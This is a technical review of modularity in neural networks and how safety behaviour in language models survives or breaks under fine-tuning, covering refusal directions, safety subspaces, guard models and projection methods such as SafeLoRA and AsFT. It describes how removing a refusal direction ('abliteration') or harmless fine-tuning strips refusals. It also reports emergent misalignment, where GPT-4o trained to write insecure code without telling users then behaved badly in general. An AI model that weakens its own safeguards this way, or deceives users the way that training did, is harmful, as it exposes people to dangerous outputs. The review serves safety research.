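A network whose neurons each respond to a mix of features might still keep its computations in separate subspaces, as the motor cortex does with preparation and movement. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of separation. At the strictest, two computations use different units. At the next, they use orthogonal subspaces that a rotation can reveal. At the loosest, their subspaces may overlap, but an invertible linear transformation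 can still separate them, as a suitable readout can separate the values of two offers whose codes overlap.

Saha and colleagues tested all three levels in small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, after training them on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology. They compared two tasks that need no common computation. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to choose between a stronger and a weaker stimulus. They removed the units or subspace for one task at a time and measured performance on both. Their score is high if each removal harms only the task it targets.

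| Activation function | Separate units | Orthogonal subspaces | Subspaces that may overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (never negative) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh (from −1 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing the units most associated with one task also damaged the other, but removing a subspace was much more selective. A developer could not contain a hazard in such a network by deleting neurons, even though its subspaces are partly separate. The softplus network had separate units for the two tasks. This fits the theory that variables tend to get their own neurons when activity cannot go below zero, though tanh and softplus also differ in other ways.

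For vision and language models, the evidence is less direct. Saha and colleagues trained a transformation to put a sentence's meaning in one subspace and its grammatical structure in another. They then tested whether they could use the meaning subspace to match a new sentence to its paraphrase, and the structure subspace to match it to a sentence with the same grammatical template. Success in this test shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but not that the model processes them separately, since the transformation was trained to pull them apart.

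Training can also produce nearly orthogonal subspaces even when nobody designs it to. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of rolls from biased dice. Each sequence came from one die, and the model had to infer that die's bias from earlier rolls. For dice from the training set, the model's activity was close to an average of learned vectors, one per die, weighted by each die's probability given the rolls so far.

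For unfamiliar dice, the model could instead rely on how often each number had come up. It represented this information in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the vectors for the familiar dice, and that subspace appeared only when the training data included enough different dice. Yan and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, accurate predictions for new tasks require activity outside the subspace for familiar ones, but not that the two subspaces must be orthogonal.

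The networks in this experiment had 128 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.09, so the right angle is less surprising than the effect of the training data. Developers might be able to encourage separate representations by varying the data, although the difference between recalling a known task and learning a new one is very unlike the difference between, say, two kinds of chemistry question.

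Separate directions in one layer may still affect each other in later layers. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activity to change its behavior. Hewitt trained one vector that steered a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If each direction stood for one feature, a longer vector would only have made the same effect stronger. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered the model toward one task but, when added together, steered it toward a third, unrelated task.

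Hewitt optimized these vectors to have strange effects, so a model may rarely produce anything like them in normal use. But they show that a right angle between a safeguard and another feature in one layer doesn't guarantee the two stay independent in the rest of the network.

### Counting how often features meet

Overlap causes crosstalk only if both features are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore combine three quantities in a measure they call effective interference:

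$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}.$$

For features $i$ and $j$, $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two made-up pairs show how different this can be from overlap alone:

| | Cosine | Active together | Product of strengths | Effective interference |
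|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.5 | 0.01% of inputs | 4 | 0.0002 |
| Pair B | 0.05 | 20% of inputs | 1 | 0.01 |

Pair B has a tenth of pair A's overlap but 50 times its effective interference. When pair A's features do occur together, however, their interaction is 0.5 × 4 = 2, compared with 0.05 for pair B. That rare case may be the one that matters for a safeguard. Costa and Tolooshams recommend looking at the three quantities separately because a single average can hide rare but strong interactions.

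One experiment examined interference between features in sparse autoencoders for a small language model, Pythia-160M. When the autoencoders' weights were tightly constrained, training reduced the overlap between features that were active together and left other overlaps alone. Autoencoders with looser constraints could keep some overlap and compensate for it in other ways. The experiment measured interference between features that the autoencoders extracted, which may not match the features the model itself uses.

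The measure also depends on the data. If two features that rarely occurred together do so more often in medical notes used for fine-tuning, $\pi_{ij}$ and their interference rise even before any weight changes. A positive value isn't necessarily harmful, since related features may support each other.

### Training for sparse activity

Developers can also try to build in separation from the start. In 2022, Anthropic researchers replaced the usual nonlinear function in a transformer's MLPs with one called SoLU (softmax linear unit), in which neurons compete:

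$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

If four neurons each receive an input of 1, each outputs 0.25. If one of them receives 4 instead, its output is about 3.5 and the others' outputs fall to about 0.04 each. This suppression resembles the inhibition that keeps most Kenyon cells and granule cells quiet. Spreading a feature over many weakly active neurons shrinks its output, which should push features toward having their own neurons.

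In blinded tests, the SoLU activation function raised the share of neurons that people could quickly make sense of from about 35% to about 60%. SoLU alone made the models perform worse, but adding a normalization step restored almost all of the lost performance. That step rescales a layer's activations and can make small ones large again, so the network may have kept some features in superposition among the weakly active neurons. Performance may therefore have recovered partly because the features were not fully separated.

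### Training for sparse weights

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

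The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger models offered a better tradeoff between performance and circuit simplicity, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The reported benefit also depends on how researchers look for circuits. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller in an ordinary model just by measuring its MLP neurons' activations instead of the MLPs' outputs. The two methods are still not equivalent, because a small circuit in an ordinary model has many connections to the rest of the network.

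The closest parallel in the brain is sparse wiring rather than sparse firing. Each cerebellar granule cell, for example, receives only a few inputs. With fewer connections, a change in one circuit has fewer ways to affect another. But Gao and colleagues aimed to make circuits understandable, and small circuits could still overwrite one another if later training changed the weights they share.

### Training separate experts

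Most mixture-of-experts models are designed to save computation by using only a few experts for each token, but they need extra memory to store the rest. Brains with sparse codes similarly save energy on firing but have to maintain many silent cells.

Some designs also aim to make the experts easier to interpret. In 2025, Yang and colleagues introduced MoE-X, which encourages sparse activity within each expert and routes tokens to the experts that will respond most sparsely. They reported performance comparable to ordinary models and features that were easier to interpret than those from sparse autoencoders. The language models they compared were about the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so the effect on performance at today's scale is uncertain.

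In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's neurons can look specialized just because the router sends that expert similar tokens. In two ordinary models of this kind, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. In Goodfire's model, the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so this explanation may not apply.

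The router's sorting of tokens might be enough to protect what an expert has learned, however its neurons would respond to tokens sent elsewhere. In the usual design, a token does not directly update the experts it isn't sent to. This resembles the gating that Masse and colleagues used, except that the router chooses experts without a task label.

A safeguard held in certain experts is protected only as long as the router sends no later training data to them. If a router chose 8 of 256 experts at random for each token, 100 tokens would leave only about 4% of the experts unused. Fine-tuning can also change the router, the attention blocks and any shared expert, so even an unchanged expert may receive unfamiliar input, as frozen weights may.

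## Whether safety-related representations are separate in language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is separate in a model's activations if it depends on a few directions that ordinary tasks hardly use. It is separate in the weights if developers can train the model on other things without disturbing the weights that refusal depends on. Neither kind of separation guarantees the other. For example, a single direction in the residual stream may depend on weights in many layers, and almost any further training may change some of them.

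### Directions for refusal

The best-known evidence for separation comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a direction in the residual stream that seems to control refusal. Removing activity along this direction made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding activity along it made them refuse harmless ones. Most other abilities changed little. The main exception was performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

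Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions with fewer side effects. Removing the original direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, but removing the new one lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average. Some of the apparent overlap between refusal and truthfulness came from how researchers had estimated the refusal direction.

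They also found that refusal depends on more than one direction. Each model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had up to five orthogonal directions that could be mixed in any positive amounts and still affect refusal. But orthogonal directions were not always independent, because removing one also weakened activity along another in later layers.

They then searched for directions that met a stricter condition: removing one must not change another's cosine similarity with the model's activity in any layer. Several directions met it, though each new one had less effect on refusal than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together weakened refusal more than removing the original direction did.

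These directions seem to produce refusal together rather than back one another up, because removing just one was enough to make a model answer some harmful requests. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions toward the same example answers, so they may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

### Looking for a safety subspace in the weights

Wei and colleagues reported in the same year as Arditi that refusal depends on a small share of a model's weights, but other abilities might depend on those weights too.

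*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a separate safety subspace in the weights: changes that affect safety should lie mostly inside it, and changes for unrelated tasks should lie mostly outside it. The paper tests five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters.

For each model, they subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it and found the main directions of this change. They then fine-tuned the safer model on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers. If $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the weights and $P$ projects it onto the main safety directions, the share of the change that lies along them is

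$$\frac{\lVert P\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}.$$

This share was similar for math and harmful answers, and similar to the share for random directions. Keeping only the part of the change along the main safety directions generally raised both math performance and harmfulness more than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the safety directions strongly affect behavior in general.

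The main safety directions sometimes had only slightly more effect than random ones. Harmful fine-tuning raised Llama 3.2 1B's average harmfulness from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. With three quarters of the directions kept, the score was 3.66 for the main safety directions and about 3.55 for random ones. In a Qwen model, one of the two random choices led to slightly more harmfulness than the safety directions. The evidence that these directions are not specific to safety is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have a large effect in general.

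In a more realistic test, a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was math. Removing the part of the fine-tuning change along the safety directions made the model less harmful, but no faster than removing random directions did, and it reduced math accuracy faster.

Safety might still have a subspace somewhere else in the weights, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the weight changes from different kinds of training. Their overlap score equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles between two subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The changes from math and harmful training overlapped more with each other than either did with the change from safety training. This may partly be because math and harmful training started from the same model, while safety training started from an earlier one. A shared starting point does not explain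 why, in another of their results, the change from training purely for safety overlapped more with the change from math training than with the change from harmful training.

They used the same score to compare activations for 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The overlap between math and harmful prompts was above chance, and it sometimes exceeded the overlap between the two harmful sets.

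The activation result shows that harmful prompts do not have a region of their own, but it does not rule out a refusal direction or a few directions that mark prompts as harmful. Suppose that math prompts and harmful prompts each produce activity in 21 dimensions, of which they share 20. The overlap score is 20/21, or about 95%, but the remaining dimensions could still distinguish the two kinds of prompt perfectly. The weight results are stronger evidence against separation, at least for linear subspaces.

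### Experts, sparse features and neurons

A mixture-of-experts model could separate harmful requests from harmless ones by sending them to different experts. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, looked for this in Mixtral 8x7B, which has 256 experts, eight in each of 32 layers. The 174 most-used experts accounted for 80% of the routing for ten harmful prompts, compared with 176 for ten harmless prompts. Most experts were about equally active for both.

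Siddiky also switched off the five experts that harmless prompts favored most. Out of 100 harmful requests, the number that the model refused or otherwise failed to fulfill fell from 24 to 14. Switching off five experts chosen by a different measure reduced it from 34 to 22. This suggests that refusal depends partly on experts that do ordinary work. But the evidence is weak, because the unmodified model's results differed by 10 between the two experiments, as much as the first drop.

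Sparse autoencoders might find safety features that are hard to see in the raw activations. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that superposition mixes safety directions with unrelated concepts. They prove that comparing average activity recovers a safety subspace of $r$ dimensions with an error of $\sqrt{r-1}$, while a good enough autoencoder can make the error as small as desired.

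The proof is only weak evidence of how entangled representations are in real models. The simple method returns one direction, so it would miss the other $r-1$ dimensions even in a network with no superposition. The proof also assumes that the autoencoder has features that each represent one concept.

One experiment used safety features from an autoencoder as the starting point for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. Gemma-2-9B reached a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 percentage points higher than with training all the weights, though the addition was only 0.19% of the model's size. A small set of directions can therefore be enough to teach a model safer behavior, but other abilities may use the same directions.

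Single neurons also carry some information about harm. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This is what you would expect if some neurons respond to harmful content but much of the useful information is spread across others.

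### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal

Developers mainly need to know whether a safeguard survives ordinary training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, and tested its general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where guessing scores 25%.

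| Model | Further training | Unsafe answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Llama | 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama | 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen | None | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen | 100 examples, all weights | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen | 5,000 examples, all weights | 57.9% | 50.6% |
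| Qwen | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 9.1% | 71.7% |

The LoRA result for Llama and the 100-example result for Qwen are more convincing evidence that refusal is especially fragile than the most striking figure, Llama's rise to 75.4% after 100 examples. In the first two cases, unsafe answers rose sharply while MMLU fell by less than five points, but training Llama on 100 examples also did a lot of damage to its general knowledge.

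Extra safety training did not prevent the damage. A version of Llama trained on 256 additional safety examples gave no unsafe answers at first, but after training on 100 Alpaca examples, 85.7% of its answers were unsafe. With about 10,000 additional safety examples, 59.6% were unsafe.

One explanation is that a few harmless examples happen to change the weights in the same way as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues therefore selected the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. After training on examples chosen by one method, the three versions of Llama still gave unsafe answers 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. A second method reduced the damage in two versions but not in the third. Choosing the data carefully can reduce the damage, but it doesn't stop ordinary training from affecting refusal.

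Guo and colleagues think that the model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer acts on that recognition. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying overtook it. Ten safety examples were enough to eliminate unsafe answers after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. Starting each answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training.

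These recoveries are suggestive, but a model that refused everything would also give no unsafe answers. Its multiple-choice scores might not show this, because those tests don't always require a written answer. Starting a response with an apology could also make a model refuse any request. To show that recognition survived, researchers would need to find that the same treatments leave answers to harmless requests intact.

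Another experiment copied activity from the safer model into the fine-tuned one, just before the first word of the answer. Copying the final layer's activity restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This result is little help in locating the damage, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word. Copying it would restore the preference wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

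### Damage to guard models

Some developers use a separate guard model to screen requests before they reach the main model. Training the main model doesn't change the guard model, but fine-tuning the guard model itself can still make it less effective. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples. On 20 harmful prompts, Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%.

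The two models failed differently. Granite Guardian's output became incoherent and its internal activity no longer resembled the original, so it had lost much more than its ability to recognize harm. WildGuard's activity still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before, even though it refused fewer of them. It seems to have kept the distinction but stopped using it properly, which Guo and colleagues suspect also happens in chat models. However, the test used only 20 prompts, and WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one.

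Hossain and colleagues attribute Granite Guardian's collapse to its safety information being concentrated in a few directions. They found that 77% of the change in Granite Guardian's activity fell within 32 safety directions, compared with 51% for LlamaGuard. But their method for choosing those directions also picked up the main ways activity varied among harmful prompts and among harmless ones. A large change in these directions might therefore reflect general damage rather than damage to safety in particular. Training on Alpaca also teaches a model to follow instructions, which is a different task from screening them.

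### Old features in new behavior

Safety training may rely heavily on features that a model already has. *Feature Drift* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on a model before chat training reconstructed its activity about equally well afterward. Some existing features became active on harmful instructions after chat training, and interventions on those features confirmed that they affected refusal.

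Shone and Dunlap's finding that fine-tuning reuses the functions of existing neurons supports the same conclusion. They compared neurons in models trained to have hidden behaviors, models that had picked up traits from apparently unrelated data, and models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Narrow fine-tuning may be unusual, though, because it leaves strong traces in a model's activity even on unrelated text, and mixing in ordinary training data mostly removes them.

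In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the broader change must have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

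Overlap between features could explain this, because strengthening one harmful behavior would partly strengthen others that depend on similar directions. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found features in misaligned models that seemed to represent badly behaved characters. Increasing activity along one of them made ordinary models misaligned, and reducing it made misaligned models behave better.

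That result fits the idea that the bad behaviors share a feature, which is slightly different from having separate features that lie close together. Nearby features would be a better explanation if overlaps measured before fine-tuning predicted which bad behaviors would spread. Harmful behaviors that depend on common features are hard to contain separately, although the same sharing might help a model recognize new kinds of harm.

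### Compact safeguards and shared knowledge

A safeguard that depends on a few directions is easier to monitor and protect, but also easier to remove. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, a label for models whose refusal direction has been removed. Spreading the safeguard through the network might make it harder to remove deliberately, but would give ordinary training more ways to disturb it.

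Compactness alone does not explain why fine-tuning accidentally damages a safeguard. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, like that of Llama 3.1 8B, a random change typically moves activity along any given direction by only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1.6%, of the change's length, so a compact safeguard should survive random changes well. But fine-tuning changes are not random. Ordinary instruction data consists mostly of requests that the assistant answers at once, so even harmless examples may push the model consistently away from refusing.

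Recognizing harm is harder to isolate than refusing, because it requires much of the same knowledge as ordinary tasks. A model needs to know some microbiology to tell whether a question about growing bacteria concerns yogurt or a weapon. Deleting that knowledge to contain a hazard could make the model worse at recognizing a disguised request. Fine-tuning on clinical notes could have the same effect by changing the model's representations of diseases and drugs.

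## Keeping safety training orthogonal to other training

If ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model away from refusing, a developer could remove that part of each training step and keep the rest. The idea is to change the weights without altering an old behavior, much as activity in the motor cortex can change within orthogonal subspaces without moving the arm. The method is meant to protect either a safeguard during later training or a model's other abilities during safety training.

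### Removing part of a training step

Training uses the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. It moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has only two weights, and its old behavior changes fastest along the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The gradient for a new task is $g = (1, 0)$, which overlaps with $u$ by 0.6, so an ordinary step would disturb the old behavior. A projected update first subtracts the overlapping part:

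$$\tilde g = g - (g \cdot u)\,u = (1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48).$$

The dot product of $\tilde g$ and $u$ is zero, so a small step along $-\tilde g$ leaves the old behavior almost unchanged. It still reduces the loss on the new task 64% as fast as the ordinary step. If $g$ had pointed along $u$, $\tilde g$ would have been zero, and the model could not have learned the new task.

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) introduced this method for networks that learn one task after another. To change the old predictions as little as possible, each update has to be orthogonal to the gradient of every output on every old example. A thousand examples with ten outputs each give 10,000 gradients. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that memory use grows with the number of stored gradients times the number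 of weights. For a model with eight billion weights, 1,000 gradients would take up 16 terabytes at two bytes per number.

The stored directions can also go out of date, because the method calculates them before the weights change. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that the method resists forgetting in an idealized setting where these directions stay fixed during training. The directions move in real networks, and the paper finds that this movement matters.

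*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) needs less storage because it works with the inputs to each layer. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the output error times the input, so every update lies within the directions of the inputs, and the method only has to store the main directions of the old inputs. In the case that was hard for EWC, the old input is (0.7, 0.7) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of the new input that lies along the old one leaves (−0.1, 0.1). The layer can learn the new answer perfectly along this direction without changing the old answer, but the weights have to change about seven times as much as in an ordinary correction.

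### Protecting abilities from safety training

Safety training can make a model worse at other things. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used projection to limit this. They calculated one gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from examples of truthful ones, then removed both directions from each safety gradient. They recalculated the two directions every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training.

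Ordinary safety training on example answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 45% to 90%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 64% to 57%. With projection, the model scored 87% on StrongReject and 63% on instruction following. The benefit was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, whose instruction-following score fell from 67% to 57% without projection and to 60% with it.

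Removing two directions from a seven-billion-dimensional space would have almost no effect if the safety gradient were random. The two kinds of training therefore probably overlap considerably, which fits the evidence that safety shares weight directions with ordinary tasks.

Sun and colleagues also tried never updating the protected directions. In one type of training, Qwen scored 3.4% on short factual questions with updates every five steps and 1.5% with no updates, about the same as with no projection (1.6%). Another knowledge test showed the opposite pattern, so this is only modest evidence that the directions stop working if they aren't updated.

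In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), either by changing all the weights or with LoRA. They did not force the updates to be orthogonal, but measured the angles after training. The attacks in the table come from a separate test.

| Model | Safety training | Successful attacks | MMLU | Math |
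|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All weights | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All weights | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B | All weights | 0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
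| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

LoRA clearly gave the better compromise. But the steep drop in MMLU scores after full training exaggerates how much knowledge the models lost. Two of the scores are far below what guessing would give, and Mou and colleagues found that the fully trained models often refused harmless requests.

To measure separation, they compared the eight main input directions of each weight change with the eight main input directions of the original weights. The largest cosines between the two sets were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. Random directions in a model of this size would give a largest cosine of about 0.06 across all the matrices, so the LoRA result is close to chance. The comparison also leaves out the thousands of weaker directions in each matrix, which other abilities may use.

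The models' activity provides more convincing evidence. In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more than full training did, yet it shifted activity less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. LoRA updates from training on finance or code overlapped more with the original weights than updates from safety training did, and they damaged general abilities more.

These experiments protected abilities from safety training, but that does not ensure that safeguards will survive later training. Guo and colleagues' Llama model lost much of its refusal behavior even when its later training used LoRA.

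### Protecting safeguards from later training

To protect a safeguard by projection, a developer first has to find the weight directions that matter for it. The methods SafeLoRA and AsFT both start from the alignment direction, which is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model.

SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects a model after fine-tuning. It projects each layer's weight change onto the alignment direction, and uses the projected change if the original one differs from it too much. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply a similar constraint during fine-tuning by adding a penalty to the loss:

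$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W_{\perp} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\Delta W_{\perp}$ is the part of the weight change orthogonal to the alignment direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Both methods do the reverse of ordinary projection, which would block movement along the directions that matter for safety. Yang and colleagues justify this by measuring how far they could move three models' weights before the models became unsafe. The weights could move 13 to 67 times as far along the alignment direction as along directions taken from harmful fine-tuning.

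They then used LoRA to fine-tune four models on 900 examples of sorting news stories by topic and 100 harmful examples. Each cell in the table gives the share of unsafe answers, then the accuracy on news stories.

| Model | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.6% / 84.3% | 5.6% / 81.2% | 4.0% / 84.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% / 90.3% | 26.4% / 87.8% | 15.2% / 92.3% |
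| Qwen-2-7B | 49.2% / 90.3% | 8.4% / 85.5% | 5.2% / 87.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.0% / 88.3% | 8.4% / 84.7% | 6.0% / 86.6% |

These improvements are large, but they appear mostly when the model is fine-tuned on harmful data. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on clean news data, only 2.4% of its answers were unsafe without protection, compared with 1.6% with AsFT.

It is also unclear how much the alignment direction contributes. Almost every direction in a space with billions of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to it, so AsFT's penalty may work partly by keeping all the weights close to where they started. Lisa, which also limits how far weights drift, reduced unsafe answers in Llama-2 to 16.8%, a much smaller reduction than AsFT's. This suggests that direction matters, though the two methods differ in other ways. A fairer test would compare AsFT with an equally strong penalty on movement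 in every direction.

Yang and colleagues also tried a method closer to ordinary projection, using harmful examples to find directions to avoid and then guiding fine-tuning away from them. Averaged across five dataset sizes, this reduced Llama-2's rate of unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for the main version of AsFT.

### What SafeLoRA costs

SafeLoRA's effects look less consistent in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a 2026 study by Canada's National Research Council. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks and chose the training settings by how well the models did on those tasks. For SafeLoRA, they reported both the safest version and the most accurate one. The table shows accuracy on science questions, then the share of harmful answers to a separate set of dangerous requests.

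| Model | Ordinary LoRA | Safest SafeLoRA | Most accurate SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.4% / 10.8% | 46.3% / 6.0% | 47.4% / 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1% / 3.6% | 67.7% / 3.3% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 75.3% / 14.2% | 76.8% / 8.3% | 76.8% / 8.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 77.7% / 5.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% | 75.9% / 9.7% |

SafeLoRA made both Llama models less accurate, and it reduced both accuracy and safety in the larger Qwen model. The results were better on grade-school math, where both Qwen models became safer and more accurate. The most accurate version of the larger Llama model lost less than one point of accuracy there, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.2%. The losses elsewhere are what you would expect if SafeLoRA removes changes that the new task needs.

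In some cases, ordinary fine-tuning did little damage to safety. The larger Llama model gave harmful answers 5.1% of the time before fine-tuning and 3.6% after ordinary LoRA training on science questions. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found severe losses. The conclusion can also depend on the test. After math training, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of dangerous requests and less safe on another.

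The automatic judge was also unreliable. After training on multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model often answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and the judge labeled many of these answers unsafe. SafeLoRA reduced the measured harm in this case from 48.7% to 4.5%, but some of that improvement came from making the answers coherent again.

### How curvature could defeat an orthogonal start

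Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that an update can start out orthogonal to a safeguard and still damage it. Their argument begins with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how much small changes in the weights alter the probabilities of a model's answers. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safety is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta.$$

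They assume that $F$ is large along only a few directions. Moving along these high-curvature directions quickly damages safety, while moving along the others has little effect.

A random step would almost entirely miss the sensitive directions, and the gradient for an unrelated task might also start out nearly orthogonal to them. But the gradient changes as the weights move. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the weights after a short training time $t$ have moved by about

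$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg.$$

The first term avoids the sensitive directions. The second may not, because the curvature of the new task can bend the path toward them.

Here is an example with two weights, $x$ and $s$. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-x - 0.1xs$ and the loss of safety be $50s^2$. When both weights are zero, the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so training changes only $x$. As $x$ grows, the gradient acquires a second component, $-0.1x$, and $s$ starts to grow too. Early in training, $x \approx t$ and $s \approx 0.05t^2$, so

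$$\text{loss of safety} \approx 50\,(0.05t^2)^2 = 0.125\,t^4.$$

The damage is 0.125 at $t = 1$ and 2 at $t = 2$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a safeguard could seem stable at first and then fail quickly.

The theory assumes very small training steps, smooth loss functions and a model that already gives ideal answers on the safety task. Springer and colleagues show that a weaker condition can replace the last assumption. The essential assumption is that $Hg$ has a substantial component along the sensitive directions. Without this component, the theory predicts no such drift.

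The general proof also has a gap, because it allows an error in the loss of safety that grows as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The error is zero in the example, so the fourth-power law holds there, but guaranteeing it for a real model would require a further condition.

The theorem also describes ordinary training, without projection. In the example, a method that removed the $s$ component from every gradient would keep $s$ at zero. Checking only the first gradient would fail, but repeated projection fails only if the sensitive directions turn as the weights change, or if the method misidentified them at the start. Springer and colleagues argue that these directions do turn. In their proof, however, the turning is a correction to the drift, not the cause of the damage.

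### Tests of the curvature theory

Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for much of the curvature. Some concentration was inevitable because 100 examples can produce curvature in at most 100 directions. Guo and colleagues made a more informative comparison. In their starting model, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions.

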